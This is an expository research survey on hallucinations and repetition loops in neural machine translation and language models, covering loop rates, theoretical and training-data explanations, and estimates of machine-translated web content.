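Exposure bias matters most when the input is unlike the training data. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English system on medical text. Hallucinations made up 1% to 2% of its translations of other medical text, but 33% to 35% for a mixture of IT, legal texts, the Koran and film subtitles. It translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it", and a line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", which sounds like a medicine leaflet.

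To find out why, they compared the probabilities the model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. On unfamiliar text, the model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few tokens. After that the two were about equally probable, so a translation that began as a medicine leaflet could continue as one and be almost as probable as the correct translation. Minimum risk training reduced the hallucination rate to between 26% and 29%.

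Wider beams made the problem worse. The rate was 27% to 28% with greedy decoding, 33% to 35% with a beam of four, and 37% to 39% with a beam of fifty. The model penalizes bad openings only in the first few tokens, and a wide beam keeps more of them past that point.

Wang and Sennrich counted fluent sentences unrelated to the source, so none of these percentages measures how often loops occur. Loops and fluent hallucinations probably begin the same way, though. Once the source has little influence, the next token depends mainly on the preceding output, and the most probable continuation may be either a stock sentence or another copy of earlier text.

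Translation systems can also fail on familiar text that has been altered slightly. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) developed a test that inserts one extra token into a sentence the system translates acceptably. They counted the new translation as a hallucination if it had almost no words in common with the old one, and found that many common designs were susceptible.

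*Hallucination*, a set of study notes published online, reports that the test broke 73% of sentences with greedy decoding and 48% with beam search. Some of the broken translations were oscillatory. A small Transformer did better, at about 15%. The test tried hundreds of different tokens, so these figures show how many sentences someone could break deliberately, and a single stray word would break far fewer. Beam search's benefit here seems to conflict with Wang and Sennrich's result, but they tested a different design on unfamiliar text.

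Raunak and colleagues found that small changes to a sentence were much more likely to cause hallucinations if the model had memorized it. They measured memorization by comparing how well the model translated a sentence when trained with and without it. They then put each of 30 common words in front of the 100 most memorized training sentences and 100 others. At least one insertion caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorized sentences but in only one of the others. The model probably reproduces a memorized translation only when the input matches the training sentence almost exactly. The model was small and was trained on only about 100,000 sentence pairs.

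Large systems are much less prone to hallucinate when their input is altered. Guerreiro and colleagues added misspellings, stray words and wrong capitals to English sentences, then translated them with ChatGPT and with models of up to 12 billion parameters. No model's average hallucination rate exceeded 0.3% at any resource level. These results are only roughly comparable with those from 2018, because the team made only a few alterations per sentence and chose sentences that all the models translated fairly well.

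### How often dedicated translators fail

The same researchers also ran the largest survey of failures on unaltered text, covering more than 100 translation directions. They tested three sizes of M2M-100, from 418 million to 12 billion parameters, and SMaLL100, a smaller model trained to imitate the largest one. The main test used 2,009 Wikipedia sentences in each of 64 directions into or out of English.

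To find loops, the survey counted how often the most frequent four-token sequence occurred in each translation, and did the same for its source. It flagged a translation if its count was at least two higher than the source's and its quality was poor. This test catches a translation that contains "has been in the" three times but not one that contains "closed" twice, so the survey measures oscillatory hallucinations and ignores over-translation. A second detector looked for translations that depended very little on the source, using a measure similar in purpose to that of Voita and colleagues.

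The table gives the average rate of all hallucinations, whether looped or fluent, for translation into and out of English.

| Model | Parameters | Low-resource | Mid-resource | High-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.35% | 0.055% | 0.005% |
| M2M-100, small | 418 million | 15.20% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M-100, medium | 1.2 billion | 12.53% | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M-100, large | 12 billion | 11.22% | 0.034% | 0 |

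Guerreiro and colleagues show the share of loops only as a heat map for each language pair, with no overall percentage. They report that nearly all hallucinations in translations into English from mid- and high-resource languages were loops. The loop rate for those languages must therefore have been at most about 25 in 10,000 translations on average, even for the small model.

Loops may have been more common in low-resource languages, even though they made up a smaller share of hallucinations there. If only a tenth of the small model's hallucinations in those languages were loops, they would affect 1.5% of translations, six times the rate of all its hallucinations in mid-resource languages.

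Larger M2M-100 models hallucinated less at every resource level, but the improvement came only in translation out of English. The average hallucination rate fell from 6.2% for the small model to 3.2% for the large one in that direction, but rose from 1.8% to 2.5% for translation into English. Increasing model size also helped little with language pairs that had almost no training data. The medium model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations for pairs such as Romanian to Armenian and Afrikaans to Zulu.

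SMaLL100, the smallest model, did far better than the model it was trained to imitate. Its decoder has 3 layers instead of 12, and Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that a weaker decoder has to rely more on the encoder's representation of the source. They did measure a higher source contribution. But SMaLL100's developers also trained it on equal amounts of data for every language pair and moved the target-language label to the encoder, so we can't tell from the survey which change helped. Its translations were also not necessarily better overall.

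Medical text didn't consistently raise the rates, unlike unfamiliar text in Wang and Sennrich's experiment. M2M-100 was trained on text from all over the web, so its training data probably included medical writing.

Guerreiro and colleagues took the sentences on which one M2M-100 model had hallucinated and gave them to another. The second model corrected loops more often than fluent hallucinations. Because the models share their training data, this suggests that loops depend less on the data than on how a particular model handles a particular sentence.

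Guerreiro and colleagues found that replacement models from outside the family worked even better. Loops almost disappeared with NLLB, ChatGPT or GPT-4, and the GPT models produced very few, if any. The test sentences may have been in the GPT models' training data, but that can't fully explain the result if NLLB did nearly as well. A publisher could therefore remove most loops at little cost by checking translations for repeated phrases and using a second system to redo those that fail.

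### How often language models loop when they translate

LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller open model that Meta released in 2023, repeated itself much more than ChatGPT and GPT-4. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, using a prompt with one example translation and test sentences from a 2023 translation competition. They counted a translation as repetitive if the model kept generating the same string until the output ended, which is a repetition loop in the strict sense.

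| Direction | Repetitive translations | BLEU, repetitive | BLEU, regular |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.18% | 6.10 | 36.71 |
| Chinese to English | 0.35% | 2.13 | 19.06 |
| English to German | 1.41% | 12.64 | 25.86 |
| English to Chinese | 1.46% | 2.08 | 29.47 |

These are high-resource languages, yet 1.41% is more than fifty times the small M2M-100 model's average rate of all hallucinations in such languages. The tests used different sentences and definitions, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. As with M2M-100, translation out of English did worse than translation into it, with a rate four times as high for Chinese and eight times as high for German.

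Loops also lower the overall score out of proportion to their number. For English to Chinese, BLEU was 27.78 for all translations and 29.47 for the regular ones, a difference of 1.69 points. If every translation counted equally, the 1.46% with loops, which scored 2.08, would lower the score by only 0.4 points. The effect is larger because BLEU pools the words of the whole test set, and a loop that runs to the length limit adds many wrong words.

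Without an example in the prompt, LLaMA-2's main problem was writing in the wrong language, which it did in 33% of translations into Chinese and 45% of those into German. One attempted fix was to add a signal, extracted from the model's attention heads, that represents the task of translating. This cut wrong-language output by 73% for Chinese to English. But when Wang and colleagues applied it to prompts with an example, the loop rate rose from 0.35% to about 2%.

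They also switched off neurons associated with repetition, which reduced loops in the same translation direction by only 9%. Both methods worked better when limited to the heads or neurons that mattered in several translation directions, probably because this left out components that the model needs for a particular language.

### Current systems and low-resource languages

More recent studies mostly report hallucinations in general. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) tested five language models on translation between Bangla and Sylheti, a related language with far fewer digital resources. Annotators checked 200 sentences in each direction and found hallucinated or inconsistent content in 15% to 17% of translations with ordinary prompts, and in 12.6% to 13.8% when the prompt included guidance on the dialect. These rates are close to the M2M-100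 averages for low-resource languages, although the annotators could mark much smaller errors than the automatic detectors would flag.

Machine translation is still mostly unusable for some languages. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found hallucinations throughout language models' translations into English from Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. Often, every translation in a set of medical conversations was a hallucination. Some hallucinations were random, some were on the right topic but unrelated to the sentence, and others translated the sentence and then added to it. Many had religious themes, and some contained racist content or misinformation. The paper gives no rate, and its list of hallucination types doesn't include loops.

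Smaller dedicated systems often learn from the output of larger ones. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) trained such systems on several machine translations of each sentence instead of one. The smaller systems hallucinated less for most language pairs, but more when translating English into Bambara, a Malian language that the larger model translated particularly badly. Extra machine translations seem to help only if the system producing them is good enough.

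None of these three studies gives a separate rate for loops. General hallucination rates are a poor substitute, since most hallucinations in low-resource languages were not loops, even in the M2M-100 models. Commercial translators still loop occasionally, as the "aspetta" example from 2026 shows, but we can't estimate how often from one example. Wang and colleagues did measure loop rates, but only for one small model from 2023 and for languages with plenty of training data.

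### What a small rate means for web pages

A page contains many sentences, so the share of pages with a loop is much higher than the share of sentences. If a system translates each sentence separately and loops with probability $q$, the chance that a page of $n$ sentences contains at least one loop is

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If LLaMA-2 translated a million pages of 30 sentences each, about 53,000 pages would contain a loop at its lowest rate, 0.18% of sentences, and about 357,000 at its highest, 1.46%. A much better translator that looped once in 10,000 sentences would still leave loops on about 3,000 pages. These estimates are for pages as they leave the translator, and they assume that loops occur at random. In practice, loops probably cluster on pages with awkward input, so fewer pages would contain loops, but those pages would contain several.

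## Does repetition in the training text cause repetition in the output?

Repetition in the training text partly causes repetition in the output. Models learn to copy earlier text because real text repeats itself, and when researchers interfered with that learning, the models repeated themselves much less. But most of the repetition that models learn from is names and technical terms recurring in ordinary writing, so a model can produce loops even if its training text contains none.

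Researchers have proposed two explanations for repetition loops. One is that repetitive training text produces repetitive models. The other is that loops come from the trained network, particularly the components that find an earlier match and copy what came next. The explanations overlap, since training builds those components out of the data, but they make different predictions. If the data alone determines how much a model loops, two models trained on the same text should loop about equally, but they may differ if the network has a separate effect.

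### Loops in a chain of words

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, blame language itself. They treat text as a Markov chain, a process in which the next word depends only on the current one. A table then holds everything there is to know: for each word, the probability of every possible next word. The inflow of a word $j$ is the sum of its probabilities over all the words that could come before it:

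$$\text{inflow}(j) = \sum_i P(j \mid i)$$

Here is an invented language of three words.

| Current word | Next: "north" | Next: "south" | Next: "of" | End of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| north | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| south | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| of | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Inflow | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.8 | – |

"Of" is the high-inflow word, because "north" and "south" both lead to it. After "of", the text returns to "of" two words later with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.81, and it continues "north of north of" with probability (0.5 × 0.9)² = 0.20. Greedy decoding would repeat "north of" forever. If "north" and "south" led to "of" only 30% of the time and otherwise ended the text, the probability of "north of north of" would fall to 0.02.

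Fu and colleagues argue that a word's inflow matters, rather than its frequency. Inflow counts every preceding word equally, however rare, so a word that almost always follows one very common word can be frequent but have an inflow of only about 1.

Their measure of repetition adds up, over loops of every length $k$, how likely a loop is to occur twice in a row:

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \operatorname{tr}\left(\frac{B^{2k}}{(\zeta n)^k}\right)$$

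$B$ is the table without the end column, $\zeta n$ is the average number of words that can follow a given word, and the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ picks out the paths that return to their starting point. The paper calls $R$ the average repetition probability, although it can exceed 1. In the example, $R$ is 3.1, and it drops to 0.5 if the two 0.9s become 0.3s. Under greedy decoding, it is infinite.

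They use this to derive upper bounds on $R$, which rise with inflow and with how uneven the probabilities in the table are. Chen and Wang's later measurements fit the effect of unevenness. The truncation in nucleus sampling makes the distribution more uneven, so it can worsen repetition at a fixed temperature.

To test the theory, Fu and colleagues merged high-inflow pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens before training. In a small translation system, the share of repeated word pairs in the output fell from 5.1% to 4.2% with almost no change in BLEU. In a language model trained on Wikipedia text, the share was 28.6% for the best version, compared with 36.8% for nucleus sampling and 91.7% for greedy decoding. Human raters who scored 120 texts from each method saw little difference in repetition, giving the new method 3.40 and nucleus sampling 3.38, where higher is better. In the sample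 text that the paper prints to show the improvement, the statement that a battalion was involved in Operation Iraqi Freedom appears four times with small variations.

A chain in which each word depends only on the previous one can't explain a loop like that one. Fu and colleagues extend their result to real models by assuming that a real model's probabilities differ from the chain's by random amounts that average zero. Self-reinforcement violates this assumption because it always pushes the probabilities in the same direction.

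### Training on more and less repetitive text

The most direct test of the data account is to train models on text with different amounts of repetition. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) did this with five collections: Wikipedia articles, web pages, legal texts, PubMed papers, and arXiv papers. They scored every passage by the share of its two-word sequences that were duplicates, sorted each collection by this score, and cut it into six parts of equal word count. Then they trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part and had it continue ordinary text from the same collection.

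Within each collection, models trained on more repetitive parts produced more repetitive text, with more than ten times as much repetition in the output as in the training text. The correlation alone doesn't show that repetition in the training text was the cause, because sorting text by repetition also sorts it by anything correlated with repetition. The most repetitive Wikipedia passages, for example, are probably full of tournament results and lists of ships. The same level of repetition in two collections could also lead to quite different levels in the output.

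So they intervened with a method they call repetition dropout. The model trains on the full collection, but whenever a two-word sequence occurs more than once in a passage, there is a 60% chance that the model can't attend to any of its occurrences. In a control, they hid the same number of words at random. The table gives the share of duplicate two-word sequences in greedily decoded text, with the model's perplexity on real text in brackets.

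| Training | Wikipedia | Legal texts | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.1% (22.0) | 51.7% (16.1) | 74.0% (80.4) |
| Random words hidden | 38.3% (23.5) | 38.8% (18.9) | 63.4% (91.8) |
| Repeated words hidden | 9.8% (28.3) | 10.2% (20.7) | 25.2% (107.0) |
| Human text | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

This result is strong evidence that learning from repetition makes models repetitive. It is weaker evidence that the data, rather than the network, is the cause, because the method doesn't change the data. The model is still trained to predict the repeated words, but without access to the earlier ones. Removing that access is also how one would stop a network from learning to copy, so the result also fits the view that the network is the cause.

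Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs from Wikipedia and found that almost half were grammatical, such as pairs with an article or a preposition. About a quarter were specific to the text's subject, such as the lobster's Latin name in an article about lobsters, and another quarter were stock phrases such as "pair of". When they hid the earlier occurrence from a trained model, only the subject words became noticeably harder to predict. Models therefore seem to learn repetition mainly from passages that stay on topic, which nobody would want to remove from a corpus.

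Li and colleagues go further and argue that fixes based on rival explanations work only because they also reduce learning from repetition. Their argument is good for inflow. Merging all high-inflow pairs affected 31.1% of the words in the Wikipedia text and lowered duplicate four-word sequences from 32.6% to 28.4%. Merging only the pairs that were also repeated affected 8.1% of the words and lowered duplicates slightly more, to 27.1%. Merging the same number of high-inflow pairs at random raised duplicates to 37.6%.

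The argument is less convincing for methods that penalize any word the text has already used. ScaleGrad, which adjusts the training updates to favor new words, reduced duplicate four-word sequences to 4.4%. When it was applied only to repeated words, which were 19% of the total, it reduced them to 6.9%. When it was applied to the same number of randomly chosen words, it still reduced them to 10.9%, more than three-quarters of the full improvement. Repeated words were the most useful ones to penalize, but penalizing other words also helped.

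They also call self-reinforcement a by-product of learning from repetitive text. This is consistent with real text, where the second appearance of a subject word is more probable than the first. Their other evidence is a few sample outputs in which a model trained with repetition dropout avoids endless loops. Unlike Xu, Liu and colleagues, they didn't paste in copies of a sentence and track its probability, so the claim is plausible but not well tested.

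The pattern seems to hold in larger models. Among Meta's OPT models, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then improved little, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. Li and colleagues also trained LLaMA-2-7B further on instructions and answers, then had it continue Wikipedia articles. Before this training, 47.8% of the two-word sequences in its output were duplicates. Training on Alpaca, a standard instruction set with 5.5% duplicates, lowered that to 15.1%, while training on a set made from Wikipedia passages, with 10.3% duplicates, raised it to 54.1%. However, the two sets differ in much more than repetition, since Alpaca contains answers to questions and the other set contains article continuations. The evidence is therefore a correlation based on three or four data points.

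### How copying gets into the network

If training text teaches copying, there should be some amount of repetition below which the copying components never form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for this threshold by training 60 small models on artificial text that varied in the frequency and reliability of repetition. In a passage that has already contained "South Crater", frequency is how often a word like "South" appears again, as a share of all words, and reliability is how often "Crater" then follows.

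Induction heads formed only when the two were high enough together, and reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. The fitted boundary is

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

The old continuation has to follow about 89% of the time if 1% of the words are recurrences of this kind, but only 16% of the time if 90% are. Models trained on real web text that saw no more than 16 tokens at a time never developed induction heads, presumably because such a short window rarely contains the same pair twice.

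In these experiments, induction heads formed only when the training text contained repetition, but repetition alone was not enough. When Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which each word was independent of the one before, no induction heads formed by their main measure, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. They measured attention heads, not loops, so the link to looping depends on the evidence that induction heads contribute to it.

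Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained three models of one billion parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of English text. They trained the first normally. For the second, called HAPAX, they removed the incentive to copy by ignoring the model's errors on any token that completed a pair of adjacent tokens already seen in the passage, which was 31.7% of all tokens. For the third, they ignored errors on the same number of tokens, chosen at random.

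The test was to repeat a string of random tokens, which a model can only do by copying. Early in training, the normal model was right 93.7% of the time, the random control 93.5%, and HAPAX 13.3%. HAPAX also had fewer and weaker induction heads, and it copied less in the text it generated. Unlike repetition dropout, this method left every word visible to the model, so the difference must come from which predictions counted toward the loss. Training may even have discouraged copying slightly, because the copied continuation was never the right answer among the tokens that still counted.

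A model could predict 31.7% of the tokens in a standard corpus from an earlier pair, and almost all of this repetition is presumably legitimate. Machine-made loops add to it, and a page of "answer answer answer" is an unusually pure example of reliable repetition. But training would still often reward copying if all such pages were removed.

Repeating whole documents, by contrast, can reduce a model's overall performance. For *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% were unique and 10% came from a small set of documents shown many times. When that set was equal to 0.1% of the training data and was shown 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did little better than one less than half its size.

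The proposed explanation for the harm is that the model uses its capacity to memorize the repeated documents. In a rough calculation, a model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one with 400 million about 2.2. If the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth of its training text perfectly and becomes as bad as the smaller one on the rest, its average loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly below the original 2.0. The harm is greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. With few repeats, the model can't memorize the documents, and with very many, the set is so small that memorizing it takes little capacity.

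Repeated training data harmed copying most. When 3% of the data was repeated, at the most harmful number of repeats, models performed on ordinary text as if they were at most 15% smaller, but on a copying test as if they had a third as many parameters. The test text was eleven copies of the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Models normally find each copy easier to predict than the last, which is the same effect as self-reinforcement. In the worst-affected small models, extra copies made no difference to prediction.

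A corpus full of duplicate documents might therefore produce a model that is *less* prone to self-reinforcement, though Hernandez and colleagues didn't count loops. Two kinds of repetition in the training data have opposing effects. The model learns to copy from its context when a phrase recurs within a passage, but to recite from memory when a passage recurs across the corpus.

### Wrong translations that cause loops

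In translation, training data can cause loops without being repetitive. *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found that bad sentence pairs can also cause a different failure, in which a neural system learns to copy its input because the "translations" in its training data are untranslated copies of the source.

Raunak and colleagues tested which kind of wrong sentence pair causes oscillatory hallucinations. They added about 21,000 wrong pairs to a German–English corpus of 160,000, making roughly 12% of the training data wrong. They tried four kinds of wrong pairs, with sentences repeated on the source side, the target side, both or neither. The repeated sentences came from a set of 21 mismatched pairs, each used 1,000 times. The researchers then had each system translate the 21 source sentences and counted oscillatory hallucinations by hand.

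| Wrong pairs added | Oscillation, German to English | Oscillation, English to German | BLEU on normal test, German to English | BLEU on normal test, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 33.65 | 28.33 |
| Different sources, different targets | 0% | 0% | 33.75 | 28.61 |
| Different sources, same 21 targets | 4.76% | 0% | 33.26 | 27.93 |
| Same 21 sources, different targets | 76.19% | 47.61% | 34.03 | 28.67 |
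| Same 21 sources, same 21 targets | not reported | not reported | 33.89 | 28.54 |

Pairing one source with a thousand unrelated translations produced loops in most cases. Given a German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation in future, the system wrote a line about the United States and the world in which "has been in the past" occurs twice. The pizza sentence quoted at the start of this article also came from a system deliberately damaged in these experiments.

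The other kinds of error led to different failures. When the same 21 targets were paired with many sources, the output for 8 of the 21 German test sentences was an exact copy of a wrong translation from the training data. When both sources and targets repeated, the system memorized the wrong pairs and reproduced them perfectly, which is presumably why there is no figure for oscillation.

Raunak and colleagues suggest that having to produce a different translation of the same source each time makes the decoder unstable. A simpler explanation may be that when a source sentence doesn't help predict its translation, the best a system can do is ignore the source and write generally probable text. This is open-ended writing, where loops are common.

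The percentages are less precise than they look because there were only 21 test sentences: 76.19% is 16 sentences, 47.61% is 10 and 4.76% is one. The comparison is also uneven, because the system that oscillated was trained on all 21 sources, each paired a thousand times with a wrong translation, whereas the systems with different sources were not trained on any of them. The experiment shows that a system can loop on a sentence if its training data for that sentence was nonsense, but not that such data makes it loop on other sentences. The BLEU scores suggest that translations of other sentences were fine.

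Developers often use one translation system to produce training data for another. In distillation, a teacher system translates the source side of the training corpus and a student system learns from the translations. To give a better idea of how far the damage spread, Raunak and colleagues had their damaged systems retranslate the original 160,000 sentences. They counted repetitive translations with the same test for repeated four-word sequences that Guerreiro and colleagues later used.

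The human translations contained 17 of these, as did the output of the undamaged system. The system that had oscillated on most of the 21 sentences produced 24, which is seven more in 160,000, and two of the other damaged systems produced 29 and 30. This kind of bad data therefore caused hardly any loops outside the sentences with nonsense translations.

Raunak and colleagues do report that distillation amplifies hallucinations. Their automatic method estimated 41 hallucinations in the original corpus, 120 after translation by the undamaged system, and 688 after translation by the system trained with the same 21 targets. But in almost all of these, different sources had received the same translation. To count, a translation also had to be in the 1% least similar to its source, and at most two of the repetitive translations were. The method could therefore detect almost no loops, as they acknowledge.

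Results were similar for back-translation, in which a system translates ordinary target-language text back into the source language to create extra sentence pairs. Across a million English sentences, the system trained with repeated targets produced an estimated 7,280 hallucinations, compared with 5,009 for the one with random pairs and only 3 for the one with repeated sources. At most one hallucination in any set was a loop. The experiments did not test whether a student trained on the output would loop more.

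*Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (2025) found that student models, which are trained on a teacher model's translations, produced 31% more oscillatory hallucinations (repetition loops) on average than comparable systems trained without a teacher. The increase varied widely between language pairs (±25.7), and there was none for Polish to English. Both the students and the comparison systems looped more than the teachers, so the students did not simply reproduce loops at the rate they occurred in the teachers' output.

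*Beyond Noise* (2021) studied English–French sentence pairs that differ slightly in meaning. When these pairs made up most of the training data, the systems became less confident in their predictions and produced repetitive loops more often. Marking the mismatches in the input during training reduced the problem. Such pairs are closer to what web crawling yields than 21 sentences with a thousand random translations each. In both experiments, the training text that led to loops wasn't itself looped.

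### Same text, different models

A reasoning model can loop often even when it was trained on text that rarely loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared QwQ-32B with OpenThinker3-1.5B, a much smaller model trained on QwQ's worked answers. The study used problems from a US high-school mathematics contest and counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, QwQ looped in 4% of its answers and OpenThinker3 in 30%. OpenThinker3 looped in 51% of its answers to hard problems and 13% of its answers to easy ones.

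Pipis and colleagues put the difference down to errors in learning. Suppose the teacher takes the next step of a proof with probability $1-p$ and goes back over old ground with probability $p$. If the student can't tell the right step from $n-1$ wrong ones, its best strategy is to divide the probability among all of them:

$$P(\text{each candidate step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}, \qquad P(\text{going back}) = p$$

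With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, each candidate gets a probability of 0.14, so going back is the most probable choice even though the teacher usually moves on. Greedy decoding then goes back every time. The researchers trained small networks on a path-finding puzzle with these values, and the networks looped at low temperatures. In a second version of the puzzle, where nothing was hard to learn, networks still tended to make the same small error whenever they returned to a similar position, and this was enough to cause loops.

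The puzzle is far simpler than mathematics, but the arithmetic applies more widely. It may also describe the repeated sources in Raunak and colleagues' experiment, where a thousand unrelated translations each had a tiny share of the probability, while common phrases like "has been in the" combined the shares of all the translations that contained them. In both cases, the loop comes from a mismatch between what the text contains and what the model could learn from it.

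Comparisons between different companies' models are weaker evidence. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text, much of it long repeated phrases, in 1.9% of the output from DeepSeek's models and 10.3% of the output from Qwen's. But the developers trained these models on different data, so either account can explain the gap.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, avoided this problem by comparing models trained on the Pile, as part of a study of 17 off-the-shelf models. Each run starts from two random tokens. The program adds the model's most probable next token, drops the oldest so that two remain, and repeats. The score is the share of 96 runs that end up repeating a single token forever.

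Models of about the same size, trained on the same text, scored very differently. Pythia-160M scored 0.43, GPT-Neo-125M scored 0.05, and models of the RWKV and Mamba designs, which don't use standard attention, scored 0. Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters scored between 0.37 and 0.80, while GPT-Neo models from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters never scored above 0.05. Pythia and GPT-Neo are both Transformers, so the broad type of architecture can't be the reason for the difference between them.

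In six of the seven Pythia and GPT-Neo models, the most common final token was a line break. After reaching it, Pythia kept writing line breaks, while the larger GPT-Neo models moved on. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the corpus determines which token the runs reach and something in the network determines whether they stay there. The final tokens had high inflow, as Fu and colleagues would expect, but only because they were common. Their inflow was higher than that of equally common tokens in only 1 of 13 models.

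Pythia also comes in a version trained on a deduplicated copy of the Pile, and deduplication made little difference. The 410-million-parameter model scored 0.43 with deduplication and 0.46 without it. This is weak evidence against the data account for two reasons. The deduplicated corpus was smaller, so training made about one and a half passes over it and repeated much of the text anyway. Deduplication also leaves in place most repetition within documents, which is the kind Li and colleagues studied.

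The comparison is observational. The models share a corpus and a size but differ in tokenizer, training order and optimizer, any of which might explain the difference. The test is also very different from ordinary writing. A window of two tokens leaves almost no room for the copying that keeps real loops going, and in four of six models the self-repeating tokens disappeared when the window grew to 16. The models had no prompt, and in a companion study, putting nine tokens in front of the text changed the result. Vera Zúñiga didn't check whether the models that scored 0 also loop less when they write normally.

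## How much of the web is machine-translated or machine-written?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that by August 2026, about 24% of longer web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. No comparable figure exists for machine translation. The best count, which uses crawls from before ChatGPT, suggests that machine-translated text was a small part of the English web but a large part of the web in many low-resource languages. The two kinds of text overlap, and AI detectors mostly don't account for translation, so the two amounts can't be meaningfully added.

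### Counting the languages a sentence appears in

To count the languages each sentence appears in, Thompson and colleagues started from the 10.9 billion sentence pairs in CCMatrix, each of which has a score for how closely the two sentences match in meaning. Their program went through the pairs from the highest score to the lowest and built tuples, which are groups of sentences that translate one another:

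- If neither sentence was in the new corpus, the pair started a new tuple.
- If one sentence was already there, the other joined its tuple.
- If both were already there, the program moved on.

For instance, the English–Spanish pair "hello" and "hola" would start a tuple, and the pair "hello" and "olá" would add Portuguese to it. Keeping only one copy of each distinct sentence reduced the corpus from 21.7 billion sentences to 7.9 billion. Many tuples still contained near-copies in the same language that differed mainly in punctuation or capitalization. Removing those left 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

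The researchers then estimated translation quality with CometQE, a model that scores a translation against its source without a human reference translation. They scored a sample of one million sentence pairs in each of eight translation directions.

| Languages in the tuple | Share of tuples | Share of sentences | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 42.9% | 74.5 |
| 3–4 | 26.2% | 29.7% | 72.7 |
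| 5–7 | 8.1% | 15.7% | 70.4 |
| 8 or more | 3.2% | 11.7% | 68.3 |

Quality fell with every step in all eight directions. The total drop ranged from 3.3 points (Japanese to English) to 8.8 points (Chinese to English). Thompson and colleagues conclude that machines produced most of the translations in the larger tuples. Cost also supports this conclusion, since few publishers would pay people to translate tips for boat owners into eight languages.

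The quality scores are indirect evidence, though. A sentence can join a tuple by matching just one of its members, so small mismatches could build up as the tuple grows, and sentences that don't quite translate each other would also score badly. Topics also change with the number of languages. When professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of sentences in two-language tuples and 40.1% in tuples of eight or more. Religion rose from 3.4% to 5.4%, perhaps because people have translated scripture into so many languages. If so, some of the most widely translated text is human work.

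### What the 57% figure means

The last three rows of the table add up to 57.1% of sentences in the corpus, which contains only sentences that have at least one translation. Headlines have wrongly turned this into a claim that AI generated 57% of the text on the internet.

In the underlying crawls, 9.4% of distinct English sentences and 17.5% of distinct French sentences had a translation in at least one other language. These figures overstate the amount of translated text because they include the originals. For example, the English articles about boats count toward the 9.4%, although they were apparently written in English. The method can also miss machine translations, either because CCMatrix never matched them with their source or because they exist in only two languages and look like ordinary human translations.

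Two trends suggest that machines produced a large part of the web text in low-resource languages. In the ten languages with the most text in CCMatrix, a sentence and its translations spanned 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 in the ten with the least. A large fraction of all sentences in lower-resource languages also had at least one translation. If most of the translations in these languages are machine-made, then so is a large part of the text.

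There is no direct evidence for either half of that argument in the smallest languages. CCMatrix reports total sentence counts for only 54 of the 90 languages, so Thompson and colleagues couldn't calculate the translated share for the 36 smallest. The quality scores cover only English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, because CometQE is most reliable for languages like these. The conclusion is plausible, but it extends a pattern from larger languages to smaller ones. It also describes an older web, since CCMatrix dates from 2021 and its crawls predate ChatGPT.

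### Machine translation in corpora and small Wikipedias

Developers filter the pages they crawl, so the share of machine translation in a corpus can differ from the share on the web. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined Google's C4 and found that Google Patents contributed more text than any other website. Many of its English pages are machine translations of patents filed in other languages. The researchers could tell this without a detector because a patent's record shows which country's office received it.

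Audits of multilingual corpora have mostly found problems more basic than machine translation. For *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer and colleagues had volunteers read samples from 205 single-language parts of five large collections. At least 15 parts contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. In 2023, Google researchers inspected samples in 498 languages for MADLAD-400, a corpus built from Common Crawl, and dropped 79 of the languages. Neither audit estimated the overall share of machine-translated text. People who don't speak a language can often recognize garbled text or text in the wrong language, but they are unlikely to notice a fluent machine translation.

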